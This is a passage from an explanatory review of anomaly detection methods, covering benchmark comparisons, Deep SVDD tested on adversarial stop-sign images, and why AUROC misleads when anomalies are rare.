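| Local | It is unusual only compared with its neighbours | Local outlier factor, nearest neighbours |
| Cluster | It belongs to a small group of similar anomalies | PCA, one-class SVM, HBOS, COPOD |
| Dependency | Each feature is ordinary but the combination is not | Connectivity-based and local outlier factors, nearest neighbours |

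PCA detects departures from the main directions of variation. HBOS and COPOD score each feature separately, so neither stands out on dependency anomalies. For example, a patient's height and weight can each be common even if the combination is rare. Nearest-neighbour distances did poorly on clustered anomalies, probably because each anomaly has others close by.

The average ranking can therefore mislead a user who knows which kind of anomaly to expect. The local outlier factor was among the best methods for local anomalies and did well on dependency anomalies, yet its average AUROC over all four kinds was 0.791, the lowest of the 14 methods. Kar and colleagues' own method had the highest average, at 0.925. It repeatedly moves each point towards the weighted mean of its neighbours and uses the total distance travelled as the anomaly score. Nearest-neighbour distance averaged 0.911, which was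 not statistically significantly lower. Kar and colleagues also report that the original ADBench study found no unsupervised method significantly better than all the others.

Knowing the kind of anomaly in advance can help even with a single method. When Kar and colleagues tuned their method's settings separately for each kind, its AUROC on dependency anomalies rose from 0.834 to 0.880. A user without labelled anomalies couldn't tune it this way.

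*Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger comparison with different results. It covers 45 detectors on 47 ADBench datasets, with five random seeds each. The detectors were trained only on normal data, using half of the normal data in each dataset. The paper's own method came first, with an average AUROC rank of 5.7, followed by a diffusion-based method and one based on graph neural networks. Kernel density estimation, a classical method with no learned representation, came fourth, ahead of most of the 23 deep detectors.

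The winning method trains a network $f$ to output $-z$ for each normal input $z$, and scores a new input by the length of $f(z)+z$. This length should be larger for inputs unlike the training data. The network also receives a time value between 0 and 1, left over from the generative method it adapts, but changing this value at test time made little difference. The method's average rank was 5.7, so several other methods did better on a typical dataset. When Li and colleagues applied it to raw images, with the digit 1 as normal and the digit 7 as the anomaly, its AUROC was only 0.76.

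The winning method's main practical advantage is speed. It took 1.5 seconds to score a census dataset with 299,285 rows and 500 columns, while the second-placed method took 48,942 seconds (over 13 hours). Kernel density estimation compares every new input with all the stored training data, so it was on average almost 5,000 times slower than the winning method at scoring large datasets.

### Adversarial stop signs

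None of the anomalies in these tests were made to evade the detector. Ruff and colleagues also tested Deep SVDD on adversarial examples, images altered slightly by an attacker so that a classifier mislabels them. They trained it on 780 ordinary pictures of stop signs from a German traffic-sign collection. The test set contained 270 ordinary stop signs and 20 adversarial ones, made with an attack that needs only the classifier's decisions.

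| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| One-Class Deep SVDD | 80.3 ± 2.8% |
| Autoencoder | 79.1 ± 3.0% |
| Soft-boundary Deep SVDD | 77.8 ± 4.9% |
| Isolation forest | 73.8 ± 0.9% |
| Kernel one-class SVM / SVDD | 67.5 ± 1.2% |
| Kernel density estimation | 60.5 ± 1.7% |

Learned features helped more here than on CIFAR-10, where kernel density estimation had matched Deep SVDD. But the test can't establish that Deep SVDD is better than the autoencoder. The 1.2-point gap between them is smaller than the standard deviation over ten random seeds. There were also only 20 adversarial images, so moving one from the bottom of the ranking to the top would change the AUROC by 5 points. Deep SVDD also ranked some genuine stop signs, photographed from odd angles and badly cropped, among the most anomalous images.

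A more serious limitation is that the attack aimed only to fool the classifier, so the experiment did not test how well the detector would withstand an attack aimed at both. An attacker who knew about the detector would keep altering the image until the classifier mislabelled it and the image's anomaly score fell below the threshold. Deep SVDD is a differentiable network, so an attacker with access to its weights could compute which pixel changes lower the score fastest.

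### Familiar classes as anomalies

Using the other classes of a dataset as anomalies makes large tests easy to build, but these anomalies are clear pictures of common objects. A deployed detector may have to handle defects that nobody has photographed, or inputs halfway between normal and abnormal.

The normal data are also simpler than in most applications. A detector that accepts only cats has to recognise one class, whereas one attached to a classifier has to accept all of the classifier's classes. The wider the range of normal inputs, the more likely an anomaly is to resemble one of them, as dogs resembled cats in the experiment by Li, Lu and colleagues.

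Scores for the same method also vary between papers. Deep SVDD averages 84.8% on Fashion-MNIST in the comparison by Gui and colleagues, but 87.4% and 90.3% in two others described earlier. *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* reports an even larger gap. Its implementation of a classifier with focal loss, which gives more weight to hard examples, reached 97.5% on the ImageNet benchmark, while earlier work had reported 56.1%. The paper suggests that the earlier version may not have balanced normal and auxiliary images within each batch. A difference of a few points between methods tested in different papers is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

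### Rare anomalies

In the one-class CIFAR-10 test, nine in ten images are anomalies, but in deployment anomalies may be thousands of times rarer. Suppose one input in 10,000 is an anomaly, and a detector catches 95% of anomalies with a false alarm rate of 5%. Out of a million inputs, it flags 95 of the 100 anomalies and 49,995 normal inputs, so about one alarm in 500 is real. If each alarm takes a minute to check, the operator spends almost nine hours checking alarms for each anomaly found.

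In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs are anomalies, and the detector catches a share $q$ of them with a false alarm rate $\alpha$, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi q}{\pi q + (1-\pi)\alpha}.$$

For half of the alarms in this example to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.0095%, or one in 10,500 normal inputs. Performance at or below that rate can change the AUROC by at most 0.01 percentage points, because this range covers so little of the curve.

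A detector with the higher AUROC can therefore be the worse choice. Suppose detector A ranks every anomaly above 99.9% of normal inputs but below the remaining 0.1%. Its AUROC is 99.9%, yet at a false alarm rate of 0.0095% it catches nothing. Detector B ranks 60% of anomalies above all normal inputs and cannot distinguish the other 40% from normal data. Its AUROC is only 80%, but at the same false alarm rate it catches at least 60% of anomalies. An operator who can check only 150 alarms per million inputs would catch more anomalies with detector B.

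Benchmarks are often too small to measure very low false alarm rates. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.0095% requires about 32,000 normal test inputs with no false alarms, but a CIFAR-10 benchmark that treats one class as normal has only 1,000 normal test images.

Some studies also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots the share of flags that are correct against the share of anomalies caught. It shows errors that AUROC does not. On dependency anomalies, the method of Kar and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.834 but scored only 0.390 on this measure. However, the measure depends on the share of anomalies in the test. A detector that ranks inputs at random scores about 0.9 if nine in ten inputs are anomalies and about 0.0001 if one in 10,000 is. A benchmark score therefore does not carry over to a system where anomalies are much rarer.

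Too many false alarms can make operators slow to respond to real ones, a problem called alarm fatigue. *Real-time anomaly detection in base station testbeds via scalable kernel density estimation framework* (Witulska, Szczukiewicz and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector designed with this problem in mind, for the equipment Nokia uses to test its mobile base stations. The detector estimates the density of each measurement separately and flags an observation if any one measurement is too improbable. If ten independent measurements each had a false alarm rate of 1%, this rule would flag 9.6% of normal observations.

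Witulska and colleagues therefore add a second stage that combines the alarms from many test stations and checks for a statistically significant excess. For example, if each of 100 stations independently has a 1% chance of a false alarm in a given hour, the chance of five or more false alarms in that hour is only about 0.3%, so five alarms in the same hour are good evidence of a fault that affects the whole system. A fault at a single station would not produce such an excess, so the operator still needs the individual alarms to find it.
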